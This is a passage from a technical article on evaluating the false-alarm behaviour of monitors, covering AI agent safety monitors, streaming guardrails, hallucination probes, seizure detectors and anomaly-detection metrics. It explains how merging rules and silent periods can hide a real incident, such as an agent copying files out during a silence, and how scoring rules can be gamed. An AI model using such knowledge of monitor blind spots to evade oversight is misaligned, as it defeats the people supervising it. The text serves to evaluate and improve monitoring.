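Gao's data from the AgentDojo benchmark are consistent with this. In AgentDojo, agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Gao set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per case, where a case is one task with all its attempts. With one attempt per case, a monitor that reads the visible history detected 5 of the 14 cases with an unsafe attempt. With ten attempts per case, it detected 2 of 38. This comparison is only a rough indication, because Gao made it after the main test and the two samples are small and contain different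 cases.

A monitor that looks for several problems also checks each step several times. If the company added nine more categories of harm, each with its own score and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a transcript would have 400 chances of a false flag instead of 40. If the errors were independent, the monitor would flag 33% of clean transcripts. In practice, several categories would often produce false flags on the same step, which would lower the figure.

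Drift detectors have the same problem. They compare each day's input data for a model with a reference set and raise an alert when the two differ. A detector that wrongly alarms on 5% of days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. If it tests 14 columns of data separately at the 5% level and alarms when any of them differs, the chance of a false alarm on a single day rises to 51%.

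In the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 daily checks on a standard income dataset with 14 columns. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The results depended far more on the detector than on the number of checks. The population stability index, which sorts values into ten bins and compares their shares, alarmed on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and never with 300 or more. Small batches add to the effect of compounding because 50 records leave only about five per bin, so chance differences between bins can be large enough to set off an alarm.

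The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of values in two samples, averaged at most 0.4 alarm days out of 30. If any one of 14 independent tests at the 5% level could trigger an alarm, the expected number of alarm days would be about 15. Singh does not explain how the 14 test results are combined into one daily alarm, and the method used could account for much of the difference.

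The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. It works even when errors are dependent, because the overall rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. For 14 columns, an overall rate of 5% allows 0.36% per column. To keep false flags to 1% of clean transcripts, the company would need a rate of 0.025% per step, a quarter of its present rate. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it at every batch size, so the experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Singh also gives the corrected level as about 0.7%, twice the correct value.

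A monitor that runs continuously will eventually raise a false flag. If errors are independent, the company's monitor would go 1,000 good steps on average before the next false flag. Statisticians call this number the average run length.

### Which unit to use

The operator should count false alarms by the unit each one affects, such as a call or an episode. According to Raghav, if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the workload, but if a flag stops the agent, the relevant measure is the share of episodes with at least one flag. Gao argues that the burden of false alarms on agent operators generally depends on how many tasks or runs are affected, whereas researchers usually test monitors on rows of a dataset.

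Some researchers define the false alarm rate per run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step. *E-valuator* (2025) uses the same definition for agents and sets the threshold from the highest score in each calibration run.

For Claude Code, it is appropriate to measure false alarms per action rather than per session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. If errors are independent, a session of 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic acknowledges that this rate would be a serious problem if every false block ended the session. But the agent usually finds another way to proceed, so a false block leads to one retry.

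The session matters for Claude Code's limit on repeated blocks, which returns control to the user after three blocks in a row. A retry often resembles the action that the classifier has just blocked, so a second false block is probably much more likely than the first. If false blocks were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.004³, or about one in 16 million.

Rates in different units, such as per action and per session, are easy to misread when they appear together. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would produce that figure from false alarms alone if each session had 26 harmless actions. Gusto's sessions may be shorter or its false-alarm rate lower, so this calculation doesn't show that the blocks were wrong.

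In the running example, the right unit depends on what the company does with a flag. If every flag produces a separate notice, reviewers get 440 notices a day. If reviewers open each flagged transcript once, they might open about 400 a day, or fewer than 90 if the flags cluster. Rules that merge neighbouring flags can give a number between the flag and transcript counts. If the company suspends a customer's account after any flag, the unit is the customer. A customer who runs 25 clean transcripts a month would have a 63% chance of a wrongful suspension each month if errors are independent.

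The company can avoid assuming independence by counting how many clean units in its test data contain a flag. Larger units leave fewer observations. A day's 400,000 steps make 10,000 transcripts but only 400 customer-months of 25 transcripts each. Larger units are also less likely to be entirely clean. In Gao's AgentDojo test, 31 of 82 cases contained both safe and unsafe attempts. Gao counted these cases towards both the false-alarm rate and recall. Under the more common rule, one bad item makes the whole unit bad, so these cases would not count towards the false-alarm rate.

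## Merging consecutive flags into one alarm

In the running example, the merging rule determines how many alarms the 440 daily flags produce. The software usually treats a run, an unbroken series of flagged items, as one alarm. It may also join runs that are close together or discard short ones. Each of these choices changes the number of false alarms counted in a test, even if the monitor's scores stay the same.

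### The rules, applied to one string

If a monitor flags items 2, 3, 5, 10, 14, 15 and 16 of a 16-item output, the flags form four runs, separated by gaps of one, four and three unflagged items.

**Gap closing** joins two runs of flags if the gap between them is at most *g* items. The software reads the items in order, starts an alarm at the first flag, and ends it after more than *g* unflagged items in a row. The items in a closed gap count as part of the alarm.

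| Rule | Alarms | Items inside an alarm | Share of the 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap closing | 4 | 2–3, 5, 10, 14–16 | 44% |
| Close gaps of 1 | 3 | 2–5, 10, 14–16 | 50% |
| Close gaps of up to 3 | 2 | 2–5, 10–16 | 69% |
| Close gaps of up to 4 | 1 | 2–16 | 94% |

If all seven flags are false, the same monitor has one to four false alarms, depending on the merging rule. Gap closing doesn't delay the first notice, because the software can send it at the first flag and attach later flags to it.

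**A minimum run length** removes short runs. With a minimum of two items, the single flags at 5 and 10 disappear and two alarms remain. With a minimum of three, only the run from 14 to 16 remains. If the software also closes gaps, the order of the two operations matters. Closing gaps of 1 and then dropping runs shorter than three items leaves two alarms, 2–5 and 14–16. Dropping short runs first leaves only 14–16, because the software removes the run at 2–3 before it can join it to item 5.

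**Requiring *m* consecutive flags** applies a minimum run length to live monitoring, where a run's final length isn't yet known. A counter goes up by one at each flag, returns to zero at each unflagged item, and triggers an alarm when it reaches *m*. With *m* = 2, the alarms come at items 3 and 15. With *m* = 3, the only alarm comes at item 16. Increasing *m* can delay the first alarm but can't make it earlier.

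*From Judgment to Interference* uses a rule that stops generation at the *k*-th flagged token and never resets the count. With *k* = 3, the rule would stop at item 5. A long enough clean output would also collect *k* false flags. Claude Code's limits on repeated blocks use one counter that resets and one that doesn't.

With a **silent period**, the software ignores flags on the *s* items after each alarm. With *s* = 5, the alarms come at items 2, 10 and 16. The silence after the alarm at item 10 covers items 11 to 15, so the run from 14 to 16 raises an alarm only at item 16. If the silence restarts at every flag, the rule gives the same alarms as closing gaps of up to *s* − 1 items. A false alarm can hide a real incident during the silent period. If a false flag at step 3 silences the monitor for ten steps and the agent copies files to an outside server at steps 6 to 10, the monitor raises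 no alarm about the copying.

**Grouping by cause** works across transcripts. The software gives each alarm a key, such as the type of problem plus the text that triggered it, and adds the alarm to any open group with the same key. If the monitor mistakes one dummy password for a real one in 50 transcripts, reviewers get one notice instead of 50. If the key is too broad, a real theft of credentials could end up in the same group as the dummy password, and a reviewer who dismissed the group would dismiss the theft too. Evaluators can also count by group. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper on a small language model for computer security, reports recall per labelled group on a queue of security alerts.

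### When persistence helps

Requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm filters out most isolated errors but not errors that last. The table below applies this rule to the running example, first with independent errors and then with hits and false flags that both come in runs of five. An incident counts as caught if an alarm occurs during it.

| Flags required in a row | Incidents caught (independent) | False alarms a day (independent) | Incidents caught (runs of five) | False alarms a day (runs of five) |
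|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 of 10 | 399 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 9.4 of 10 | 0.4 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 7.2 of 10 | 0.0004 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 3.3 of 10 | almost 0 | 8 of 10 | 80 |
| 6 | 0 of 10 | almost 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

If errors are independent, requiring a second consecutive flag removes 99.9% of the false alarms but makes the monitor miss about one more incident every two days. If errors come in runs of five, raising the requirement changes nothing until it reaches six flags, and then the monitor can't catch any incidents. Real monitors probably fall between these cases. To judge whether requiring consecutive flags will help, an operator should therefore check how long the runs of false flags are. The operator should never require more flags than there are items in the shortest serious incident.

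### Conventions in seizure detection

Researchers who detect epileptic seizures from body sensors or brain recordings have long counted events as well as single readings. Their data resemble a monitor's output: there is a verdict every few seconds or less, and the problem is rare but lasts for many readings. But these researchers don't agree on a rule for merging readings into events.

Böttcher, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Intra- and Inter-Subject Perspectives on the Detection of Focal Onset Motor Seizures*, used a wristband and a classifier that gave a result every two seconds. They filled gaps of up to 30 seconds between positive results, removed isolated positives, and counted a run as an event if it lasted between 6 seconds and 10 minutes. Two single positives separated by a 30-second gap become a 34-second event, long enough to count, if the software fills gaps first, but both disappear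 if it removes isolated positives first. On six patients whose data they had not used for training, the system detected six of eight seizures and raised 13.4 false alarms a day.

In *Automated Epileptic Seizure Detection Based on Wearable ECG and PPG*, Vandecasteele, De Cooman and colleagues (2017) looked for sudden rises in heart rate in 701 hours of recordings from 11 patients. They counted false alarms within one minute of each other as one. Their three sensors produced 1.80 to 2.11 false alarms an hour, and the wristband, which produced 1.80, found 32% of the 47 seizures. The merging rule applies only to false alarms, so using it requires knowing when the seizures occurred. A patient wearing the device would still get every alarm, unless the device stayed silent for a minute after each one.

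Yang, Truong and colleagues (2022), in *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting*, counted all false alarms within the same hour as one. Their system predicts seizures instead of detecting them, and each warning lasts an hour, so the rule matches what a patient would experience. It also limits the count to 24 false alarms a day.

Different merging rules make published false alarm rates hard to compare. Vandecasteele and colleagues' wristband had the equivalent of 43.2 false alarms a day, more than the 24 possible under the one-hour rule. If its false alarms came at random times, about 83% of hours would contain at least one, so the one-hour rule would cut the count by more than half, to about 20 a day, without any change to the device. Böttcher and colleagues list the 43.2 next to their own 13.4, from the same model of wristband. They advise caution about such comparisons because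 their study covers a particular type of seizure, but the difference in merging rules is another reason.

In *Hybrid Spike-Encoded Spiking Neural Networks for Real-Time EEG Seizure Detection*, Mehrabi, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2026) classify half-second windows of brain activity, each overlapping the next by half, and raise an alarm only after ten positive windows in a row, or about 2.5 seconds. Their two networks had 0.82 and 0.62 false alarms a day on continuous recordings. In the validation data, the better network wrongly flagged about 3% of seizure-free windows, which at four windows a second would be about 11,000 false flags a day. The false-alarm and false-flag rates come from different samples of the recordings, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how many false flags the ten-window rule can remove. If errors were independent, ten in a row would almost never occur, so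 the remaining false alarms probably come from disturbances that last several seconds.

That paper's abstract lists these rates alongside per-window F1 scores of 0.834 and 0.893. Per-window F1 scores don't show how many seizures the system catches when it needs ten positive windows to raise an alarm, so readers can't combine them with the rates to describe the alarm system.

### What AI monitors do

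Monitors that stop a response often leave no later flags to merge. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a stream guardrail as a monitor that classifies each token as the model generates it and blocks the response at the first token it classifies as unsafe. This is the case *m* = 1, and each response can have at most one alarm because generation ends there. According to the paper, the guardrail often blocks sensitive but harmless text because it can't see the tokens that come next.

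HaloGuard 2.0, the classifier by Lenin and colleagues, uses *m* = 2 with an exception for a single very high score. Its verdict then stands for the rest of the response, which has the same effect as a silent period of that length.

Another way to merge flags is to check less often. Yu and colleagues' monitor checks after each sentence, which they describe as a middle option between checking every token and checking only the finished response. Ten suspicious tokens in one sentence then lead to a single verdict. The monitor checks the whole response so far while the model writes the next sentence, and users see only sentences that have passed. If an operator let the response continue after a flag, later checks would probably flag it again because of the same sentence.

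Trigger rules also affect comparisons between monitors. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares several streaming monitors, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores tokens as they arrive. It counts a response as flagged if the monitor triggers at any point, and it leaves every monitor on its default trigger rule. This is a fair way to choose between finished products, but it doesn't show which monitor produces the better scores, since some of the difference may come from the trigger rules.

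Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how long false flags last. Their probe estimates, at each step of a model's reasoning, whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong, and flags the step if the estimate is above 0.5. For each chain of reasoning they calculate

false-flag run length = falsely flagged steps ÷ runs of falsely flagged steps,

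and then average over the chains. They also measure lingering time, the number of steps for which the probe keeps flagging after the model has corrected itself.

In one of their examples, these measures record false flags that a count of alarms can miss. A model asked when Descartes lived starts making false claims about his birthplace at step 15 and returns to the question at step 22. The probe's score is 0.77 at step 16, 0.88 at step 21 and still 0.71 at step 29, where the reasoning ends. Steps 22 to 29 are a false run of eight, and the lingering time is also eight, though it might have been longer if the model had kept writing. Merging combines this run with the correct flags just before it into one alarm. If any overlap with the incident makes an alarm correct, the event count includes no false alarms.

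Extra false flags can lower the average run length, which is a weakness of the metric. If a monitor has one false run of nine steps and then adds nine single false flags, the average falls from 9 to 1.8. The number of false runs therefore needs to appear beside the average. Lu and colleagues report this metric on a scale from 0 to 100, which lets readers compare methods but doesn't show how many steps a typical false run lasts.

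The metric also depends on the labels. In another example, a puzzle about golfers' rankings, the score rises above 0.5 at step 12 and falls below it again by step 15. The labels mark the first error at step 24, so the metric counts the earlier flags as a false run. But Lu and colleagues write in their commentary that the model makes a false claim at step 12.

### A monitor that never switches off

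Counting merged alarms favors monitors that flag continuously. Suppose an agent takes 14,400 steps a day, one every six seconds. On a day without incidents, a monitor that flags every step has one false alarm, because all its flags merge into a single run, while a monitor that flags two steps in a row on six separate occasions has six. By this count the first monitor looks six times better, although its alarm carries no information. On a day with three incidents, its single alarm overlaps all three, so with lenient matching it detects every incident and has no false alarms.

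The remedy is to report the share of output under alarm as well:

share under alarm = items inside alarms ÷ all items.

The always-on monitor has a share of 100%, and the one with six short false alarms has 0.08%. A perfect monitor's share would equal the base rate per item, 0.0125% in the running example. Leaving out the items that belong to incidents gives the share of clean output under alarm, which is easier to interpret when incidents are long.

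Yang, Truong and colleagues report this quantity as time in warning, the time spent in a warning state divided by the total recording time. They also combine sensitivity (recall per seizure) and false alarms into one score:

score = ½ × (sensitivity − false alarms per day ÷ 24 + 1).

A system that always warns has a sensitivity of 1 and, under the one-hour rule, about 24 false alarms a day, so it scores about 0.5. A system that never warns also scores 0.5. If an uninterrupted warning counted as one false alarm, the always-on system would score 0.98. The score is reasonable only because each hour of false warning counts as a new false alarm.

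An upper limit on the length of an event can create a different loophole. Böttcher and colleagues count only runs of up to 10 minutes. If the software discards longer runs, a detector that works normally all week and then gets stuck on for one night will not have that failure counted. A detector that is always on would also have no false alarms, but it would be easy to notice because it would find no seizures. Splitting long runs into 10-minute pieces would keep these failures in the count, and a full day of false alarm would count as 144 false alarms.

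The share under alarm can't replace the count of alarms, because the two often move in opposite directions. In the string of 16 items, merging flags across larger gaps reduces the alarms from four to one but raises the share under alarm from 44% to 94%. The share under alarm also doesn't apply directly to monitors that stop a response, since their alarms have no duration. The comparable measure for those monitors is the share of harmless output that users never received.

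### Fixing the rule before the test

If evaluators try several merging rules on the test data and report the one with the best result, the published false-alarm count will be too low. The choice of rule can also change which of two monitors appears to have fewer false alarms. Suppose two monitors run on the same clean transcripts. The clustered monitor raises 80 groups of five false flags, with one unflagged step between neighbouring flags in each group. The scattered monitor raises 200 false flags, all in different transcripts.

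| Rule | False alarms, clustered monitor | False alarms, scattered monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No gap closing | 400 | 200 |
| Close gaps of 1 | 80 | 200 |
| Close gaps of 1, then drop single flags | 80 | 0 |

The scattered monitor is better under two of the rules and worse under the third. All three results are correct, but only one describes what the operator's reviewers would see.

The rule for merging flags should therefore depend on how the alarms will be used, and evaluators should write it down before seeing any test results. The longest gap to merge across depends on how long an incident can pause before the reviewer would consider it a new one. The required number of flags depends on the length of the shortest incident that matters. Mehrabi and colleagues, for example, note that the shortest annotated seizures in their data last about 10 seconds and span at least 39 windows, so a requirement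 of ten flags is well below the number that even a short seizure could produce.

The written rule should also include details that papers tend to leave out, such as the order of operations, whether gaps are measured in items or seconds, and what happens at the end of a transcript. It should also say whether merging applies to all alarms or only to false ones. A rule that merges only false alarms can't run in a live system, because the false alarms haven't been identified yet.

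After reporting the main result, evaluators can repeat the calculation with other settings, such as gaps of 0, 1, 3 and 10 steps and minimums of one, two and three flags per alarm. For each setting, they would list the false alarms, the incidents caught and the share of steps under alarm. They don't need to run the monitor again, because the flags stay the same. If two monitors rank the same under all plausible settings, the choice of rule hardly matters for comparing them. Otherwise, the comparison is valid only for operators who merge flags in the same way. Publishing the position of every flag would let others redo the comparison with their own rule.

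## Matching alarms to real incidents

After merging, a test yields two lists, the monitor's alarms and the labelled incidents, each with a first and a last item. Evaluators then need a rule for deciding which alarms belong to which incidents. Under the most lenient rule, any overlap, an alarm and an incident match if they share at least one item. Two measures follow:

incident recall = incidents that overlap at least one alarm ÷ all incidents

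alarm precision = alarms that overlap at least one incident ÷ all alarms

In the running example, when errors come in runs of five, incident recall is 80% and alarm precision is 9.1% (8 of 88 alarms). If errors are independent, the monitor catches practically all ten incidents, but unflagged steps split some of them into several alarms. There are then about 14 correct alarms and 399 false ones, so alarm precision is 3.5%. Splitting the correct alarms further would raise that figure without catching more incidents. Counting each caught incident once avoids this problem and gives a precision of 10 ÷ (10 + 399), or 2.4%.

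Most research on matching rules comes from time-series anomaly detection, in which software looks for unusual stretches in sensor readings or server data. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of metrics in that field, recommends the composite F-score when one warning during an incident is enough. This score is the harmonic mean of incident recall and precision per time step. In *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022), Huet, Navarro and Rossi describe a way to exploit it. Suppose a monitor flags all of one 1,000-step incident and scatters 100 single flags evenly over the rest of the data. The scattered flags catch every incident longer than the spacing between them, and precision per step is at least 90.9%, even though nearly all of the monitor's 101 alarms may be false.

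### Stricter matching rules

A minimum-overlap rule counts an incident as detected only if alarms cover a set share of it. If the errors of the monitor in the running example are independent from step to step, it flags at least three of the five steps in an average of 9.4 of 10 incidents, at least four in 7.4, and all five in 3.3. If it flags either all of an incident or none of it, it detects 8 of 10 whatever the minimum. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes time-aware precision and recall, which use a minimum overlap. Each is a weighted sum of a detection score, which depends on whether the overlap reaches the minimum, and a portion score, which depends on how much of the range overlaps.

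Evaluators can also set the minimum overlap as a share of the alarm's length. A monitor that never switches off would then fall short of the minimum, because its single day-long alarm overlaps every incident but consists almost entirely of good steps.

Tolerance margins extend each incident by a few items in both directions, making matching more lenient. They are useful when labellers can't say exactly where an incident starts, but they make chance matches more likely. Suppose a monitor flags one step in each of many 40-step transcripts, and each transcript has a five-step incident well away from its ends. Flags placed at random would hit 12.5% of the incidents on average, or 37.5% with a margin of five steps on each side.

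*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this with a formula long used to compare clusterings:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) ÷ (best possible score − expected random score)

If the margin raises the monitor's incident recall from 60% to 70%, the recall adjusted for chance falls from 54% to 52%, so the apparent improvement is no more than chance would produce. Margins also cause a problem when incidents lie close together, because one alarm can fall within the margins of two incidents. Huet and colleagues note that some window-based metrics can then give a precision above 100%.

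One-to-one matching pairs each alarm with at most one incident and each incident with at most one alarm. If one alarm covers two incidents, the evaluator counts one hit and one miss. If three alarms fall within one incident, one is a hit, and the evaluator must decide whether the other two are false alarms or harmless duplicates. A reviewer who receives each alarm separately spends extra time on the duplicates, but they aren't wrong, so it makes sense to report them as a separate count.

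### Point adjustment

Many papers on anomaly detection use a scoring method called point adjustment. If the monitor flags at least one item of an incident, the evaluator counts every item of that incident as flagged, then calculates precision, recall and F1 per item. *Navigating the Metric Maze* gives the rationale that a human operator who receives one correct flag can find the rest of the incident in the surrounding data.

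The flaw is that one lucky flag can turn into a large number of hits. Take a text of 1,000 tokens with one 100-token incident, and a monitor that flags 5% of tokens at random. By the compounding formula, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one token of the incident and so getting full credit. The average counts are:

| | Hits | False flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
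| Unadjusted | 5 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Point-adjusted | 99.4 | 45 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The random monitor can score even higher by flagging less often. With a 2% flag rate, it finds the incident 87% of the time, and when it does, its F1 is about 0.92.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) first showed on real benchmarks that point adjustment can give random scores a high F1. Random scores reached an F1 of 0.80 to 0.97 with the adjustment, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 without it. Many published methods had reported only adjusted results, so their high scores were no evidence that they worked better than chance. Point adjustment can also greatly raise a real detector's scores. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

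Counting alarms and incidents would have shown that the random monitor performs poorly. It catches the incident, but about 43 of its roughly 48 alarms are false. Point adjustment obscures these false alarms because it counts every point in a caught incident as a hit, while each false flag counts only once. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) therefore also uses an event-wise version, in which a long incident counts no more than a short one.

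Point adjustment inflates F1 most when incidents are long and make up much of the data. In the running example, where incidents are short and rare, it raises F1 only from 0.16 to 0.20 if the monitor's errors are independent, and not at all if the monitor flags either every step of an incident or none of them. A random monitor that flagged 5% of steps would have an adjusted F1 below 0.01.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, PA%K, adjusts an incident only if the monitor has flagged more than *K*% of it. At *K* = 20, the monitor that flags 5% of tokens at random would almost never get credit for the 100-token incident. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists such coverage requirements among the main defences against random flagging.

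### Range-based precision and recall

Researchers have also proposed metrics that give partial credit for partial overlap. *Precision and Recall for Range-Based Anomaly Detection* (Lee, Gottschlich and colleagues, 2018) gives formulas for versions of precision and recall that do this. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (Tatbul, Lee and colleagues, 2018), by most of the same researchers, then tests them on seven datasets. The metrics are meant to give every incident the same weight regardless of length, and to let users decide which features of an overlap matter.

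The recall score for one incident is

α × *E* + (1 − α) × *C* × *S*.

*E* is 1 if any alarm overlaps the incident and 0 otherwise. *S* is the share of the incident that lies inside alarms, and users can give some positions more weight, for instance to reward early alarms. *C* is 1 if only one alarm overlaps the incident and smaller if several do, typically 1 divided by their number. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much detecting the incident at all counts toward its score. Range-based recall is the average score over all incidents.

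Range-based precision is the average of *C* × *S* over all alarms, where *S* is now the share of the alarm that lies inside incidents and *C* depends on how many incidents the alarm overlaps. It omits *E* because an alarm can touch an incident without being precise. In their experiments, Tatbul and colleagues use α = 0, *C* = 1 and equal weights for all positions unless they say otherwise.

For example, suppose a 20-step transcript has incidents at steps 4–7 and 14–17. The monitor flags steps 6, 7, 8 and 12, which count as two alarms, one at steps 6–8 and one at step 12. The alarms cover half of the first incident and none of the second, so range-based recall is 0.25. Two-thirds of the first alarm and none of the second fall inside an incident, so precision is 0.33. Setting α to 0.5 would raise recall to 0.375, because the monitor flagged part of the first incident.

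Averaging over alarms lets a detector inflate its score by fragmenting its alarms. Huet and colleagues built a deliberately useless detector that flags every other reading in one easily recognised incident and every reading outside it. On data from a water-treatment testbed, this produced about 470 short correct alarms, which outweighed the two very long alarms covering everything else. The detector's range-based F1 was 0.99, compared with 0.46 for the best real detector. Setting *C* below 1 would reduce recall for the fragmented incident, but that is only one of the 35 incidents.

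### Affiliation metrics

Huet and colleagues propose affiliation metrics, which measure how far apart alarms and incidents are in time. They wanted an alarm that narrowly misses an incident to score better than one that misses it by a long time, without requiring users to choose a tolerance margin or other settings.

The calculation first divides the timeline into one zone per incident by assigning each moment to the nearest incident. In the 20-step example, the zones are steps 1–10 and steps 11–20. It then compares each distance with that of a point placed at random in the same zone:

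precision score of a flagged moment = probability that a random point is at least as far from the incident

recall score of a moment in the incident = probability that a random point is at least as far from it as the nearest flagged moment

Averaging these scores within each zone, and then over the zones, gives precision and recall. Zones without flags don't count towards precision. A score of 1 means perfect placement, and a random guess would score about 0.5.

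In the example, each step counts as an interval of length one. Steps 6 and 7 lie inside the first incident and score 1. Step 8 is on average half a step from that incident. A random point in the zone is at least that far away half the time, so step 8 scores 0.5. The precision for this zone is therefore 0.83. Step 12 is on average one and a half steps from the second incident and scores 0.3. Recall is 0.90 for the first zone and 0.425 for the second.

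| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Any overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Point adjustment | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Range-based, default settings | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Affiliation | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Per-step and range-based recall are equal here only because both incidents have the same length. Affiliation gives the highest recall and F1, partly because it gives the flag at step 12 some credit for an incident that begins two steps later. This credit is reasonable if a reviewer reads on from the flagged step, but not if software blocks only that step.

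On the water-treatment data, the affiliation F1 of the deliberately useless detector drops to 0.69, which is below the best real detector's 0.83 but above the 0.64 and 0.68 of the other two. On a dataset of New York taxi journeys, the useless detector has the highest affiliation F1 of all. This happens because flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision just over 0.5, so F1 is at least 0.67. It is therefore better to look at precision and recall separately, or to treat 0.67 as the baseline.

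Random detectors can also do well if they get several attempts. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the metrics that replaced point adjustment on six benchmarks. A single random run reached 90% of the best real detector's affiliation F1 on at most 11% of the data series. That share rose above 25% with the best of three random runs and to 98% with the best of 41. PA%K and metrics based on the precision-recall curve barely changed, except on one benchmark when there were many attempts. A researcher who tries several random seeds and reports only the best result would inflate their score in the same way.

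Affiliation metrics are also a poor fit for agent transcripts. False alarms in a transcript without an incident wouldn't count, because the transcript has no zone. In the running example, 9,990 of the 10,000 transcripts have no incident. Joining all the transcripts into one timeline would create zones for them, but then an alarm about one customer's agent could raise the score because it was close to an incident involving another customer's agent.

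### What a good metric would have to do

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, wrote down nine properties that a metric should have and checked 37 existing metrics against them by mathematical proof. In simplified form, the properties are:

1. Catching another incident raises the score.
2. A further alarm in an incident that the monitor has already caught lowers it.
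3. Adding a false flag without adding an alarm lowers it.
4. More false alarms lower it.
5. Moving false flags around within a clean stretch, without changing their number or the number of alarms, doesn't affect it.
6. A monitor with no false flags in a clean stretch scores higher than one with a single false flag there, if both raise equally many alarms in a given incident and agree everywhere else.
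7. Flagging more of an incident raises the score, if this adds no alarms.
8. An earlier first flag in an incident raises it, if the numbers of flags and alarms stay the same.
9. Moving a flag to an earlier item of the incident raises it, if this adds no alarms.

No metric has all nine, and none has more than four.

| Metric | Properties it satisfies |
|---|---|
| F1 per item | 1, 5, 7 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 1, 5, 6 |
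| Range-based recall | 1, 5, 7, 9 |
| Range-based F1 | 7 |
| Affiliation F1 | none |

All 37 metrics fail properties 2 and 4, which concern the number of alarms. None of these scores can therefore replace an alarm count, which largely determines how much work reviewers have.

The table makes the metrics look worse than it should, because a single counterexample is enough for a metric to fail a property. For example, precision per item fails property 3 only because a monitor with no hits has a precision of zero however many false flags it raises. If the monitor has at least one hit, an extra false flag always lowers its precision. An operator would rarely compare two monitors that both have no hits. The number of properties a metric satisfies therefore doesn't measure how useful it is.

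Wagner and colleagues designed a metric, LARM, that satisfies all nine. But LARM subtracts more for each false alarm than it adds for all detections together, so a monitor that catches every incident and raises one false alarm scores below a monitor that never flags anything. Their second metric, ALARM, has a setting for how many false alarms one caught incident makes up for, with a default of two. At that setting, the monitor in the running example scores about −32 if its errors come in runs of five, while a silent monitor scores 0. The company's monitor would score above 0 only if the setting were higher than ten. The company should choose the setting based on how many false alarms it would accept to catch one incident, rather than rely on the default.

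The nine properties also assume that the labels are correct, that every alarm has some downside, and that incidents don't overlap. The assumption about labels is especially doubtful for text.

### Scoring spans of text

For a hallucination detector, an incident is a span of text such as an invented name. Obeso and colleagues give each entity the score of its highest-scoring token, which at any threshold is equivalent to the any-overlap rule. They treat correct entities the same way, so chance flags add to the false alarms as well as the hits, which avoids the main flaw of point adjustment.

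Random flagging can still score better than chance if hallucinated spans are longer than correct ones. In one of Obeso and colleagues' test sets, the median span has 5 tokens and a tenth of spans have 13 or more. A probe that flagged 5% of tokens at random would flag at least one token in 23% of 5-token spans and 49% of 13-token spans. Long spans often contain relational errors, which connect real names in a false way. For example, in "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy exists but the claim may be wrong. Comparing the detector with random flagging on the same spans would show how much of its score comes from span length.

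The score covers only annotated entities, so a flag on an ordinary word between two names counts as neither a hit nor a false alarm. But in the trial where the system declined to answer, any token above the threshold stopped the response. A false-alarm rate measured on entities can therefore understate how often such a system would interrupt correct text.

Coverage can be misleading because annotated spans are often wider than the error. If "born in 2002" has four tokens and only the last is wrong, a probe that flags exactly that token covers 25% of the span. A minimum overlap of 50% would count this as a miss, although the probe located the error more precisely than the annotation did. Obeso and colleagues account for this in training by adding a term that depends only on the highest-scoring token in each span.

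Annotators may also disagree about where an error is. Suppose a model writes that a real scientist worked at a real university where she never worked. One annotator marks the university, another marks the scientist's name, and a third marks the whole sentence. If any overlap counts as a match, a monitor that flags the university's name has an incident recall of 100% by the first and third annotators' labels and 0% by the second's. This rule allows for differences in span length, but it doesn't help when spans don't overlap at all. The 84% agreement in Obeso and colleagues' human check doesn't measure this kind of disagreement, because the human judged spans that the language model had already picked out.

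Evaluators can score the monitor against each annotator separately and report the range. They can also score one annotator's spans against another's using the same matching rule. If two annotators each find only 70% of the incidents the other marked, a monitor with 70% recall may be performing as well as can be measured with their labels.

Annotators can also disagree on the number of incidents. One might mark a sentence with a false name and a false date as a single error, while another marks two. If the monitor raises one alarm for the whole sentence, it catches one of one incident by the first count. By the second count, it catches two of two if any overlap counts as a match, and one of two under one-to-one matching, where each alarm can match only one incident. One-to-one matching is the better choice if an editor would correct the name and miss the date, but any overlap should count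 if the system deletes the sentence, since that removes both errors.

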